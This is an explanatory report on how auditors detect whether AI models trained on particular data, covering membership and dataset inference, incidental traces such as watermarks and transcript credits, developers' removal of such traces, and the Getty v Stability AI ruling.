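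Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed this method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They also argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training items they find while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other items, rather than by average accuracy. The method can work fairly well on small models by this standard. Chen and Pattabiraman used it with 128 reference models to find 27.21% of a small image classifier's training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other pictures.

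### Performance on language models

Membership inference is much harder on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out how well the Likelihood Ratio Attack could do. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

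For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Repetition made training items easier to detect. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten passes.

Even among the 1,000 items with the highest membership scores for one model, 287 were not in its training data. An outside auditor would probably do worse, because Hayes and colleagues knew the model's architecture and could train the reference models on data from the same pool.

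The latest results are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. Detection improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. If the scores of used and unused items follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.68 means a test with a false positive rate of 1% would find only about 5% of the items a model trained on.

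*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. A model may train on an item only once among an enormous number of others, and outsiders can rarely assemble comparable data for reference models. Near-duplicates also make it harder to separate used items from unused ones, because a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and a lightly edited copy no longer matches the original.

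Preprocessing edits documents before a model trains on them. For example, a corpus builder may remove an article's line breaks and replace its email addresses with placeholders. If the article's owner then tests the published version, the model may predict the parts that preprocessing changed no better than if it had never trained on the article.

Traces, by contrast, are easier to learn because the same processing is repeated across many examples. An auditor can see a logo that many clips share without measuring tiny differences in loss.

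### How dataset inference combines weak scores

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced dataset inference for classifiers in 2021. Classifiers tend to place their training examples further from the boundary between classes than other examples, and the method uses this difference. They showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that the success of membership inference falls toward chance as the training set grows. Dataset inference can still detect the use of a whole collection, because weak evidence from many examples can add up to strong evidence.

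Suppose that training on an item shifts its score by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This is almost useless for a single item. Given one used item and one unused item, a tester who picked the one with the more suspicious score would be right only about 51.4% of the time. If the tester has *n* items in each group, the usual statistic for comparing two averages is

*t* = 0.05 / √(2/*n*) = 0.05 · √(*n*/2).

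With 100 items per group, *t* is about 0.35, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 36% of the time. With 10,000 items per group, *t* is about 3.5, and the probability falls to about 1 in 5,000. Random variation between items largely averages out in the larger groups, although the scores themselves are no better.

Maini and colleagues' 2024 version for language models has three main steps:

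1. The owner provides the suspect data and a held-out set that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. The tester divides each set into two parts.
2. On one part of each set, the tester calculates 52 different membership scores for every item and finds the weighted combination that best separates suspect items from held-out ones.
3. The tester applies the same weights to the remaining items and runs a *t*-test on the two averages.

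The division matters because a combination chosen from 52 scores will usually separate the items used to choose it, even if the model trained on neither set.

The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile with some of the data held out. With 1,000 items, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile at a p-value below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both sets came from the held-out data. But 0.1 is a lenient threshold, since it allows a false accusation in one case out of ten. The method also needs access to the model's loss, so Maini and colleagues imagine a trusted arbiter getting that access and running the test.

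### When a difference in preprocessing looks like training

The *t* statistic measures the difference between two groups, whatever caused it. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles. The suspect items are web pages converted to plain text, and the held-out items are drafts exported from a word processor, with different quotation marks and spacing. A model trained on neither set may still predict the web versions slightly better, because it trained on other web pages in the same format. If this shifts the scores by 0.05 standard deviations, *t* is again about 3.5, and the test wrongly indicates that the model trained on the suspect items.

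More data makes the error worse. With 40,000 items per group, the same difference in formatting gives a *t* of about 7. The tiny p-value would be evidence that the two sets differ, but not that the model trained on either.

Maini and colleagues showed this kind of error for membership inference. They compared Wikipedia passages that the Pile's builders had kept out of training with passages written after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither, yet a popular test separated the two with an AUC of 0.7, wrongly identifying the older passages as training data. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which membership scores separated unused mathematics problems from unused general questions with an AUC of 0.95.

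Different subject matter explains those results, but different preprocessing can produce similar ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires that nobody who reads an item can tell better than chance which set it came from. Sets whose text was extracted with different programs fail this requirement. An auditor therefore couldn't use FineWeb as the held-out set in a test for C4, because Mansour and Heckel's classifier could usually tell the two corpora apart.

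Correcting for a mismatch afterwards is risky. Braun tests for training by looking at a model's internal activations. In simulations with no training on the suspect data, one version of the correction gave false positive rates from 3% to 99%, depending on the number of control items. With a better correction, a test on a real model gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the correction.

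### Classifiers that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that mismatches between training items and unused items had distorted much of the research on membership inference. They took eight benchmarks for comparing methods, each with a set of items from the training data and a set of unused items. They then built simple "blind" classifiers that examined the items without querying a model. If the two sets were comparable, these classifiers could do no better than guessing.

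The blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight. The table gives either the AUC or the share of training items found at a fixed false positive rate (FPR).

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Found at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
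| arXiv, all papers against one month | Found at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Found at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Found at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Found at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Most of these benchmarks compare older items with newer ones. WikiMIA's training items come from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its unused items from pages written after the start of 2023, so a classifier can do well based only on which words appear. The last two rows are more relevant here because preprocessing revealed which items were training items.

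LAION-MI's unused captions are machine translations from other languages, meant to resemble LAION's English captions. The translation program couldn't produce certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so any caption in LAION-MI with one of those characters had to come from the training set. A check found that the two sets looked alike on average, but it missed these characters because they appear in fewer than 1% of captions.

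The Gutenberg benchmark uses old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. It matches training books with unused ones by publication date, but the training books were added to the library earlier. In between, the library changed the standard text at the front of its files, so a link that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The blind classifier still found 16.6% of the training books without such formatting, so the text of the books themselves also differed.

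The ".htm" link is a preprocessing trace. In the benchmark, it is evidence only of when the library prepared a file. If a model wrote ".htm" when asked to continue a Gutenberg header, that would be some evidence that it had trained on files from before the ending changed.

Methods do worse when researchers remove these differences. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that common methods perform worse on cleanly divided data, and Shi and colleagues found that a mismatch between the sets could change the AUC by up to 0.42. An auditor should therefore always run a blind classifier on the suspect and held-out sets. If the classifier can tell them apart, whatever distinguishes the sets could also explain a difference in the model's scores.

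Dataset inference can give a false positive even when a blind classifier can barely tell the suspect and held-out sets apart. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a single blogger's posts, then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not trained on, with other unused posts as the held-out set. A blind classifier barely beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.520, but dataset inference still wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the posts, with a p-value of 0.002.

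The researchers attribute this to differences in topic between posts. Part of the problem may be that they took several passages from each post, which a *t*-test wrongly treats as independent observations.

### Can these tests prove anything?

Zhang and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem, because a data owner still couldn't measure the false positive rate by retraining a commercial model without the suspect item. Existing methods therefore look for substitutes for this retraining, three of which they reject.

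| Substitute | Objection |
|---|---|
| Items published after the training data was collected | They differ in topic, style and the events they mention |
| Items from just before and just after the collection date | The test covers only a short period, and the developer may have visited that site much earlier |
| Unpublished drafts of the suspect items | The final version is more polished, and other websites may have quoted it |

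The last objection applies to Maini and colleagues' proposal. If a developer trained a model only on websites that quote a newspaper's article, dataset inference would detect the article's influence but wrongly indicate that the developer had used the newspaper's copy.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: a randomly chosen planted mark, a watermark with a random key, and *extraction*, in which the model reproduces a long passage word for word. Extraction does not involve a random draw by the owner, so they offer a rough calculation instead. If a tester tries *P* prompts and each has *U* plausible continuations, all about equally likely, then

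false positive rate ≲ *P* / *U*.

With 1,000 prompts and a trillion plausible continuations, the rate is at most about one in a billion. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one obvious continuation, so the answer "5 6 7 8" reveals nothing about a model's training data. But a news passage of two or three unusual sentences has so many plausible continuations that the exact number, which nobody can count, hardly matters.

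### Held-out data made afterwards

The main way to handle missing held-out data is to generate it. Zhao and colleagues cut the owner's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and trained a language model on some of them. They then used the model to generate new endings for the remaining passages. The original endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set, with each pair of endings following the same beginning.

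Generated text differs from human text, so using it could easily create the mismatch it is meant to avoid. When GPT-4 models paraphrased the texts, a classifier could separate originals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.990, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were far more common in the paraphrases. With the trained generator, the AUC fell to 0.522.

They correct for the remaining difference by training two classifiers to tell original endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspected model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, they attribute the improvement to training, because the text-only classifier already accounts for the difference in writing. Without this correction, the test falsely indicated that a model had trained on the data, with a p-value below 0.001.

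On 16 parts of the Pile, the full method detected every real use at a threshold of 0.05 and raised no false alarms. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 paper's threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false alarms.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested the method on much smaller sets, about the size of evaluation benchmarks. The method was right in only 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly all the sets that had been used in training. With so little text to learn from, the generator wrote endings that were easy to distinguish from the real ones, and the membership scores added almost nothing. This mismatch largely disappeared when the generator had nearly all of one part of the Pile to train on. An owner with a large archive could therefore use the method more safely than a blogger with a few hundred posts.

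Synthetic data also doesn't answer the objection about quotations. Other websites may have copied the original endings, but they couldn't have copied the synthetic ones, which were generated years later. A model trained only on those copies could still predict the original endings better than the synthetic ones, and the text-only classifier would not correct for this.

Another reply is to control the errors statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds to existing methods a way to limit the expected share of false accusations among all accusations. This would help an auditor who tests thousands of items at once. But the method still has to estimate how items not used in training behave, so an auditor who estimated this from badly matched items would probably get a misleading guarantee.

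### Does the same objection apply to traces?

Incidental traces, which nobody planted as a test, were not drawn at random either, and the comparison models are not the suspected model retrained without the marked material. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore applies to these traces too.

A trace's strength as evidence of training data depends on how many other outputs were plausible. Whisper's ZDF credit comes close to extraction, because the model could have written countless other things. By contrast, only a few JPEG grid spacings are common, so the calculation used for extraction gives no useful limit on the chance of a coincidental match.

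Traces avoid the problem of mismatched held-out data. An auditor who looks for a logo in neutral outputs doesn't need a set of unused clips, so formatting differences between two sets can't create a false result. A false result can instead come from a poor choice of comparison models. If the suspected model's decoder or tokenizer differs from theirs, the auditor may mistake an effect of the model's design for an effect of its data.

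An auditor can also use traces to test for a whole dataset. Gobeajă and colleagues do this with accidental associations between words and labels. In one check, they trained classifiers on a group of datasets, with and without one of them, and the change in the associations always matched the missing dataset best. This check comes close to the retraining that Zhang and colleagues ask for, but it was possible only because the researchers controlled the training.

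### Newer tests

Several recent methods need less access or offer better control of errors. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares the suspected model's behavior with that of reference models. The method made no mistakes when the datasets came from different distributions. When they came from the same distribution, it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not trained on the owner's data in one test and 3 of 20 in another. The same-distribution case is harder, but more realistic for an owner whose competitors publish similar material.

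Researchers have also extended dataset inference to image generators and, most recently, to models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box method for tabular models. These models take a table with known answers as part of the input and predict the answers for new rows. The auditor can therefore test for memorization by changing the input, for example by copying the test rows into it with wrong answers. A model that still predicts the right answers may remember them from training.

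The method combines 678 such measurements, each weak by itself. An outside auditor calculates them for several tables that the model did not train on, then checks whether the suspect table's measurements are unusual by comparison. The AUC was as high as 0.99 but depended strongly on the model. Models trained on real tables, or on synthetic tables derived from real ones, were the easiest to test.

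Preprocessing could mislead this method too. Wahdany and colleagues suggest using private or randomly generated comparison tables. A real hospital table, with rounded values and gaps where someone removed patients' details, might look unusual next to random tables even if the model had never trained on it. Comparison tables prepared the same way would be much safer.

Unlike most other methods, a test based on training order has a random draw, because developers usually shuffle their data before training. Models also tend to remember later items slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model predicts the items from someone else's training run better the later they came in that run. If the model has no connection to the run, its predictions can be related to the shuffled order only by chance,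 so the p-value is exact whatever the data contains.

They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The blind-classifier objection doesn't apply here, because every item comes from the same training set and only its position matters.

The test shows that one model derives from another, not that a developer used a certain dataset. It also requires the original training order, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. For open models with a public training order, the test could still help explain a trace. For example, if a company's chatbot wrote Dolma's email placeholder, the test could show whether the company had built the chatbot on an OLMo model. If it had, the placeholder might come from OLMo's training rather than from data the company added.

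The table compares the four approaches as an outside auditor or data owner would use them.

| | Incidental traces | Planted marks | Membership inference | Dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What processing did the data go through, and sometimes which source or corpus did it come from? | Did the marked version influence the model? | Was this item in the training data? | Did the developer use this collection? |
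| Access | Outputs for visible marks, more for subtle ones | Outputs, probabilities or weights, depending on the mark | Usually probabilities | Usually probabilities, sometimes only outputs |
| Data needed | None to notice a trace, comparison models to test it | Marked data and a record of the random choice | The item, plus reference models or unused items | The collection and a closely matched held-out set |
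| Control of false positives | Estimates from comparison models, often very few | Exact, if the owner chose the mark at random | No reliable rate for a commercial model | Depends on how well the two sets match |
| Main failure | Another source or the model's design produces the same mark | The developer used unmarked copies, or the model didn't learn the mark | The signal is too weak, or a near-duplicate causes it | The sets differ for another reason, such as preprocessing |

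## Which traces survive deliberate removal?

The tests so far mostly assume that the developer left the evidence in place. But many developers practice *scrubbing*, which means removing traces from the training data, the model or its outputs. They usually say they do it to improve quality, for example to keep a stock agency's logo out of generated videos or a subtitler's credit out of medical transcripts. Researchers have also tested scrubbing as a way to hide the use of data, but there are few documented cases of developers scrubbing for that purpose.

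Whether an auditor can recover a trace depends partly on when the developer removed it. A model can't reproduce a trace that was removed from all the data before training, but if the developer removed it only from the finished model or its output, someone with enough access may be able to recover it.

### Dropping marked items

The simplest approach is to drop marked items before training. A program estimates the probability that each image has a watermark, and the developer discards images above a threshold. Meta used a threshold of 0.5 for the images used to train *Make-A-Video* (2022) but still trained the video parts on WebVid-10M, so the filter did not keep Shutterstock's logo out of the training data.

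A filter also has to be extremely accurate to eliminate a common mark. Suppose 5% of 100 million images carry the same logo, and the filter catches 95% of them without discarding any clean images. The 250,000 marked images that remain make up only 0.26% of the filtered data. An auditor would now need about 1,140 unprompted outputs, instead of 59, for a 95% chance of seeing the logo. But Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion begins to imitate a face or style after training on hundreds of times fewer images than 250,000. The model would probably still learn the logo but draw it less often.

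Newer filters detect more than logos. *Kandinsky 5.0* combines a watermark classifier with a program that locates watermarks within the frame. It also counts the blocks of text in three frames of each scene and discards scenes with too much text, so that subtitles and on-screen graphics don't dominate the generated videos. This filtering probably removes many channel names and credits that could have identified a source. It also deletes caption phrases such as "The video starts", which could have been traces of the model that wrote the captions.

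Some developers keep watermarked images and label them. *AnyText2* (2024) describes an image generator that can write legible text, trained on a collection in which 25% of the Chinese data and 8% of the English data have watermarks. The developers of an earlier version had dropped about half a million watermarked images, but only for the last two passes over the data. For AnyText2, the developers added "with watermarks" or "no watermarks" to each caption, depending on the estimated probability that the image had a watermark. Users can avoid watermarks by adding "no watermarks" to the prompt.

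A model trained this way has still learned the watermarks. An auditor who knew about the labels could ask for pictures "with watermarks" and see whether a particular agency's name appeared. A generic watermark would be weak evidence, because the prompt asked for one.

### Erasing the mark

Instead of discarding the marked clips, a developer can try to erase the mark. The erasing software has to estimate what was behind the mark, and a poor estimate could leave a blurry patch.

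WebVid's logos are in the center of the picture, so erasing them badly could leave a blurry patch in the same place in millions of clips. A model could then learn the patch just as it could learn the logo.

A blurry patch in a model's output would be weaker evidence of a source than a logo, because it wouldn't contain a name, but its shape and position might still help. A patch with the outline of one agency's logo would be good evidence that the model was trained on that agency's previews, while a vague oval in the center would fit many agencies. An auditor could look for a faint patch by measuring the sharpness of each part of the frame and averaging over many unrelated videos, as Corvi and colleagues did with images to find the JPEG grid.

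A developer can also keep the watermarked clips and add clean ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *VideoFactory* for their Swap Attention video model. They combined WebVid with HD-VG-130M, a corpus of 130 million YouTube clips, and the visible watermark disappeared from the model's videos. A standard error score for generated video also improved, from 475 to about 429. They kept WebVid because a captioning model had written HD-VG-130M's captions, and they wanted the video model to handle the way people write. Its videos looked clean even though it had trained on watermarked clips, so a missing watermark doesn't rule out watermarked training data.

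### Signs of removal in images

Removing a watermark can also leave signs that are hard to see. Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, put two kinds of invisible watermark on 5,000 photographs and removed them with four methods. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the results from images on which nobody had attempted removal.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected between 68% and 99.8% of the altered images, depending on the removal method. At a rate of 0.1%, it detected between 25% and 82%. The stricter setting misses more altered images, but each detection is more likely to be correct. Suppose one image in 100 in a collection has had a watermark removed by the hardest method to detect. A flagged image then has about a 41% chance of being one of them at the 1% setting, and about 72% at the 0.1% setting.

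The classifier was less reliable on removal methods it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers left each method out of the training in turn, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.902, and the lowest was 0.767. These lower figures are more realistic, because an auditor will rarely know which method a developer used. The classifier flagged only 1 of 1,000 pictures from the image model FLUX, so it doesn't seem to confuse removal with AI generation.

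These results are for individual images, and Evennou and Kijak did not test models trained on them. A generator might learn the signs of removal if the same tool had processed most of its training images, though the models that Corvi and colleagues trained on ImageNet did not reproduce a JPEG grid. One could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a generator on cleaned photographs and another on versions of the same photographs that never had a watermark, then running the classifier on both sets of outputs. Until someone does, the classifier is mainly useful to people who can examine the training images, for example in a public corpus.

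### Removing the mark from the model

A developer can also let a model learn the mark in a part that is easy to remove. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *AnimateDiff*, which describes how to make image generators produce short animations. They wanted to learn motion from WebVid without its watermarks, blur and compression.

AnimateDiff first trained an adapter on single frames from WebVid to learn what the clips look like, leaving the original image generator unchanged. It then trained a separate motion module on the videos with the adapter in place, so the motion module was less likely to learn the clips' appearance too. To generate animations, AnimateDiff could drop the adapter and keep the motion module.

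The adapter adds an extra term to some of the model's internal calculations:

*Q* = *Wz* + *α* · *ABᵀz*.

Here *z* is the model's internal representation of the picture, *W* contains the original weights, and *A* and *B* contain the adapter's weights. The number *α* controls the adapter's strength. It is 1 during training, and setting it to 0 switches the adapter off. As Guo and colleagues lowered *α* from 1 to 0, the pictures looked better and the watermark faded.

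An auditor who has the adapter could instead raise *α* to see whether a watermark appears. If one appeared, it would be strong evidence, because the only change is the influence of the adapter, which was trained on the suspected clips. Without the adapter, the auditor would have to look for traces in the motion, such as the slow, steady camera movements common in stock footage. These would be much harder to connect to one agency.

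*VideoBooth* instead added six blocks before the model's final layer to correct the picture, and trained only those blocks and the final layer on clean videos. The earlier layers didn't change, so they probably still contain the information that produced the logo. An auditor with the weights could switch off the added blocks, but the logo might not fully return because the final layer also changed.

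The developers also used the version without the added blocks when they compared VideoBooth with other methods. VideoBooth therefore has one version that generates watermarks and another that doesn't, so an auditor should find out which one produced a video before treating the absence of a watermark as evidence about the training data.

### Filtering the output

Output filters leave the model unchanged. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues made a list of phrases to delete from Whisper's transcripts. They collected everything Whisper wrote for recordings without speech, then kept the phrases that occurred more than four times and were very improbable under a separate statistical model of English.

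The second condition keeps "thank you" off the list because people often say it. "Thanks for watching" and the Amara.org credit are both on the list, but the credit is far less probable in ordinary English, which makes it better evidence of a source. This kind of filter therefore deletes the phrases most useful to an auditor and leaves the ones that reveal almost nothing.

The filter gives users more accurate transcripts. The researchers tested it on speech recordings with other sounds added before or after the speech. Without correction, the word error rate was 104.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. Deleting repetitions and listed phrases reduced it to 17.1%. Removing the parts without speech before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%.

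Either method could hide the credits from an auditor who can only use a finished transcription service. Removing silence is more thorough, because Whisper never receives the audio that triggers most credits. A list can delete only the phrases on it, and this one came from tests with Whisper set to English, so it would probably miss the German ZDF credit. An auditor who runs Whisper directly can avoid both methods.

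### Rewritten and synthetic text

Placeholders are the easiest text traces to remove, because a developer can search for the exact string and delete it. CURA's developers did this with MIMIC's long runs of underscores. Deletion may leave its own trace, such as sentences that break off where an email address used to be. A model trained on many of these sentences might learn to stop in the same places, but nobody seems to have tested this.

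A dataset fingerprint is harder to remove because it is spread over the whole corpus. It partly survived even when Mansour and Heckel had a model rewrite texts from C4 and FineWeb.

Huang and colleagues tested their method for identifying fine-tuning data against deliberate disguise. In their scenario, a developer uses 7,000 conversations from the online clinic HealthCareMagic but claims to have used only conversations generated by ChatGPT. The developer disguises the clinic's conversations either by paraphrasing them before training or by *distillation*, in which one model trains on them and a second model learns from the first using the ChatGPT conversations.

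The clinic data's words "ChatDoctor", "query" and "consult" were still among the eight most distinctive words in the models' outputs after both attempts to disguise the data. After paraphrasing, the top eight also included "Wishing" and "Regards", which were not in the top eight for the original conversations. They may well have come from the model that did the paraphrasing, since the GPT-4 paraphrases that Zhao and colleagues tested also had telltale words. Rewriting can therefore remove some traces of a source while adding traces of the rewriter.

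The researchers also compared the datasets directly, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The paraphrased clinic conversations scored 0.966 against the originals, and the ChatGPT conversations scored 0.587. For another medical dataset, paraphrases scored 0.811 and an unrelated dataset scored 0.485.

Huang and colleagues argue that this kind of evidence is hard to avoid, because a model can't benefit from specialist data without learning its content and terminology. That is plausible for medical terms, but it can't explain why "ChatDoctor" survived, since the word is the name of a research project and has no medical value. Its survival suggests that the paraphrasing was fairly light, so the results may not apply to a developer who rewrites the data more thoroughly.

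Membership inference failed in the same scenario. Training data should have received lower scores than unused data, but after paraphrasing, the clinic's conversations averaged 0.411 and the ChatGPT conversations averaged 0.115. The researchers attribute this to the ChatGPT conversations being simpler and easier to predict. A poor comparison set may therefore explain the failure as much as the paraphrasing does.

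Fully synthetic data can remove even more traces. If a developer has one model write new articles from the facts in old ones, the original line breaks, placeholders and extraction errors will mostly disappear. An auditor may then find only the style of the model that wrote the articles. Some traces can still pass through. For example, a speech model can learn a subtitler's credit from Whisper's transcripts.

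### How robust are planted marks?

Data owners can design a planted mark to survive processing, which they can't do with an accidental trace. Wang and colleagues compared four marks for image generators under both ordinary damage and targeted removal. The ordinary damage was blur, noise and JPEG compression, and it was quite severe, with a JPEG quality setting of 15, when 75 is a common default. DIAGNOSIS and DiffusionShield both held up well.

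Targeted removal was far more effective. The researchers developed a method specifically to remove such marks and tested it on several datasets and types of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report in the supplement that detection accuracy in the SDXL tests fell from between 70% and 98% to between 49% and 59%. Guessing would give about 50%. The fine-tuned models still followed prompts about as well as before.

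*VICTOR* (2025) reports a much better result for marks in video. It describes a test for models that recognize what happens in a clip. The owner publishes slightly modified clips, and an auditor later compares the suspected model's behavior on published and unpublished ones. The audit was still right 100% of the time against four methods of defeating it, including filtering the clips and adding similar noise to some of them. According to the paper, removal changed the clips but did not eliminate the model's memory of them. The removal attempts also affected the model's performance more than the marks did.

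The contrast probably has two causes. First, VICTOR only requires a model to behave differently on clips it trained on, whereas an image generator has to reproduce the mark in entirely new pictures. Second, VICTOR's designers attacked their own method, on one model and one dataset, while Wang and colleagues developed an attack on other people's marks. Designers may overlook weaknesses in their own methods, so a mark that has passed only its designers' tests may be less robust than it looks.

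Cleaning the data makes a test for a randomly drawn mark more likely to miss real use, but it doesn't undermine a positive result, because cleaning can't make a model that never used the data favor the mark the owner drew.

### What removal costs

The table compares the five main kinds of trace, from easiest to hardest to remove. Planted marks come last because the difficulty of removing them varies so much. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested all five in the same model.

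| Trace | What removal involves | Cost to the developer | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Deleting a known string | Almost nothing | Incomplete sentences |
| Compression grids | Often only ordinary resizing | Very little | Lost fine detail |
| Visible marks | Dropping marked items, erasing marks or retraining on clean data | Lost data, or worse pictures if erasing fails | Occasional logos, blurry patches |
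| Dataset fingerprints | Rewriting or replacing much of the corpus | High, with a risk of losing useful content | Vocabulary, topics, the rewriter's style |
| Planted marks | Finding or disrupting a mark the owner keeps secret | From very little to a noticeable loss of performance | Anything from a clear signal to none |

Among traces that nobody planted, the most specific tend to be among the easiest to remove. A developer can filter out a logo or Dolma's placeholder without changing much else. Dataset fingerprints are hard to remove, but they mostly reveal how someone processed the text. If a developer cleans its data carefully, an auditor will therefore usually find more evidence of how the data was processed than of where it came from.

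### What a residue can show

Suppose hundreds of generated videos with unrelated scenes all have a blurry patch in the center. This is good evidence that something covering that part of the training clips was removed, but only if an auditor can rule out other causes. As with a JPEG grid, the auditor would have to check whether the service blurs part of each video after generating it and whether the model's decoder handles the center of the frame badly.

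Even then, the patch doesn't show who erased the mark. A corpus builder could have done it before the developer downloaded the clips, and the developer might not have known. Similarly, traces of paraphrasing show that somebody rewrote the text, or that the developer trained on another model's rewritten text.

A residue is even weaker evidence of intent. A developer who erases a logo to get cleaner videos could use the same software and leave the same patch as one who erases it to hide the source. The patch is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio for concealment over quality is close to 1. The background evidence favors quality, since the developers of AnimateDiff, VideoBooth and Kandinsky all described their removal openly and gave quality as the reason.

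Removing an invisible watermark might look more suspicious, because it doesn't make a picture look better. But some tools that remove such marks also compress or restore pictures, so a developer could destroy a mark without knowing it was there. To find out why a developer removed a mark, an auditor would need evidence from outside the model, such as internal messages or instructions to the people who prepared the data.

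## How have courts and regulators treated such evidence?

The most detailed court ruling on a preprocessing trace is *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), decided by Joanna Smith in the High Court of Justice. Getty, a stock agency, puts its name on a gray banner across the previews on its websites. Stable Diffusion, the model from the British company Stability AI, sometimes drew that banner on new pictures. The judge had strong evidence that the banners came from the training data, but Getty still lost most of its case, mainly for reasons unrelated to whether Stability had used its pictures.

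### What the watermarks proved

Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion reproduced Getty's watermark because it was trained on images containing it. They thought these images were probably varied, since a model trained many times on a single marked picture would memorize the whole picture, not just the mark.

Stability also admitted that it had trained on at least some pictures from Getty's websites, and that the English part of LAION-5B included about 12.3 million of Getty's items. It agreed not to challenge Getty's claim that 17 particular works were in the training data of several versions of its model. The watermarks were therefore good evidence that Stability had used Getty's material, but the claim that it had used particular works rested on its concessions.

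This evidence wasn't enough for a copyright claim over training, because a watermark can't show where a model was trained and Getty had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. Stability said it had trained the models on Amazon's servers abroad, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial. Getty also argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported, but Smith rejected this because the model doesn't store the pictures.

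The remaining claim was that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks by putting them on generated pictures. Getty had to show that each version of the model had, more likely than not, produced at least one watermarked picture for a user in the UK. Evidence about one version was not enough to prove the claim for another, because the versions had different training data and filters.

### Experiments and real users

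Getty's team tried to produce watermarks with four kinds of prompts: captions copied from Getty's websites, captions reworded by ChatGPT, invented captions in a similar style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". The table compares the results with the pictures Getty collected from real users. Getty owns iStock, which has its own watermark.

| Version | Watermarked pictures from Getty's main experiments | Pictures from real users | Marks that UK users probably saw |
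|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | iStock marks from a 1.x version | Getty and iStock |
| 1.3 | 16 | The same | Getty and iStock |
| 1.4 | 22 | The same | Getty and iStock |
| 2.0 | 16 | None identified | Getty |
| 2.1 | 22 | Four with Getty marks | Getty |
| SD XL | 0 | One, made before release | None |
| 1.6 | 0 | None | None |

These counts are a poor measure of how often watermarks appeared, because the person who wrote many of the prompts was interested only in getting watermarks. The results for the last two models are more informative, since Getty's team made 2,600 attempts with them and got no watermarks. A separate set of experiments, though, produced one watermarked picture from SD XL and three from version 1.6.

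Smith disregarded most of the prompts because real users were unlikely to write them. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and that prompt, "a flower in the middle of the desert", was one anybody might write. She accepted "vector art" because real users had typed it and received images bearing iStock's mark. She also accepted "news photo", partly because of a picture of Donald Trump that one user had generated with version 1.5.

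Caption prompts can still be useful to an auditor. Smith was deciding what ordinary users had seen, whereas an auditor wants to know what a model has learned. A neutral prompt can reveal that even if no customer would write it.

Stability's own experiment shows that a negative result can be weak evidence. Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions of Stable Diffusion, producing 4,000 pictures from each version, and found no watermarks. The four included version 1.4, even though Stability conceded that watermarks from the 1.x versions were "non-trivial". Even if only one picture in 10,000 had a watermark, that would be about 17,000 of the 170 million pictures that users had reportedly made on Stability's website by October 2022.

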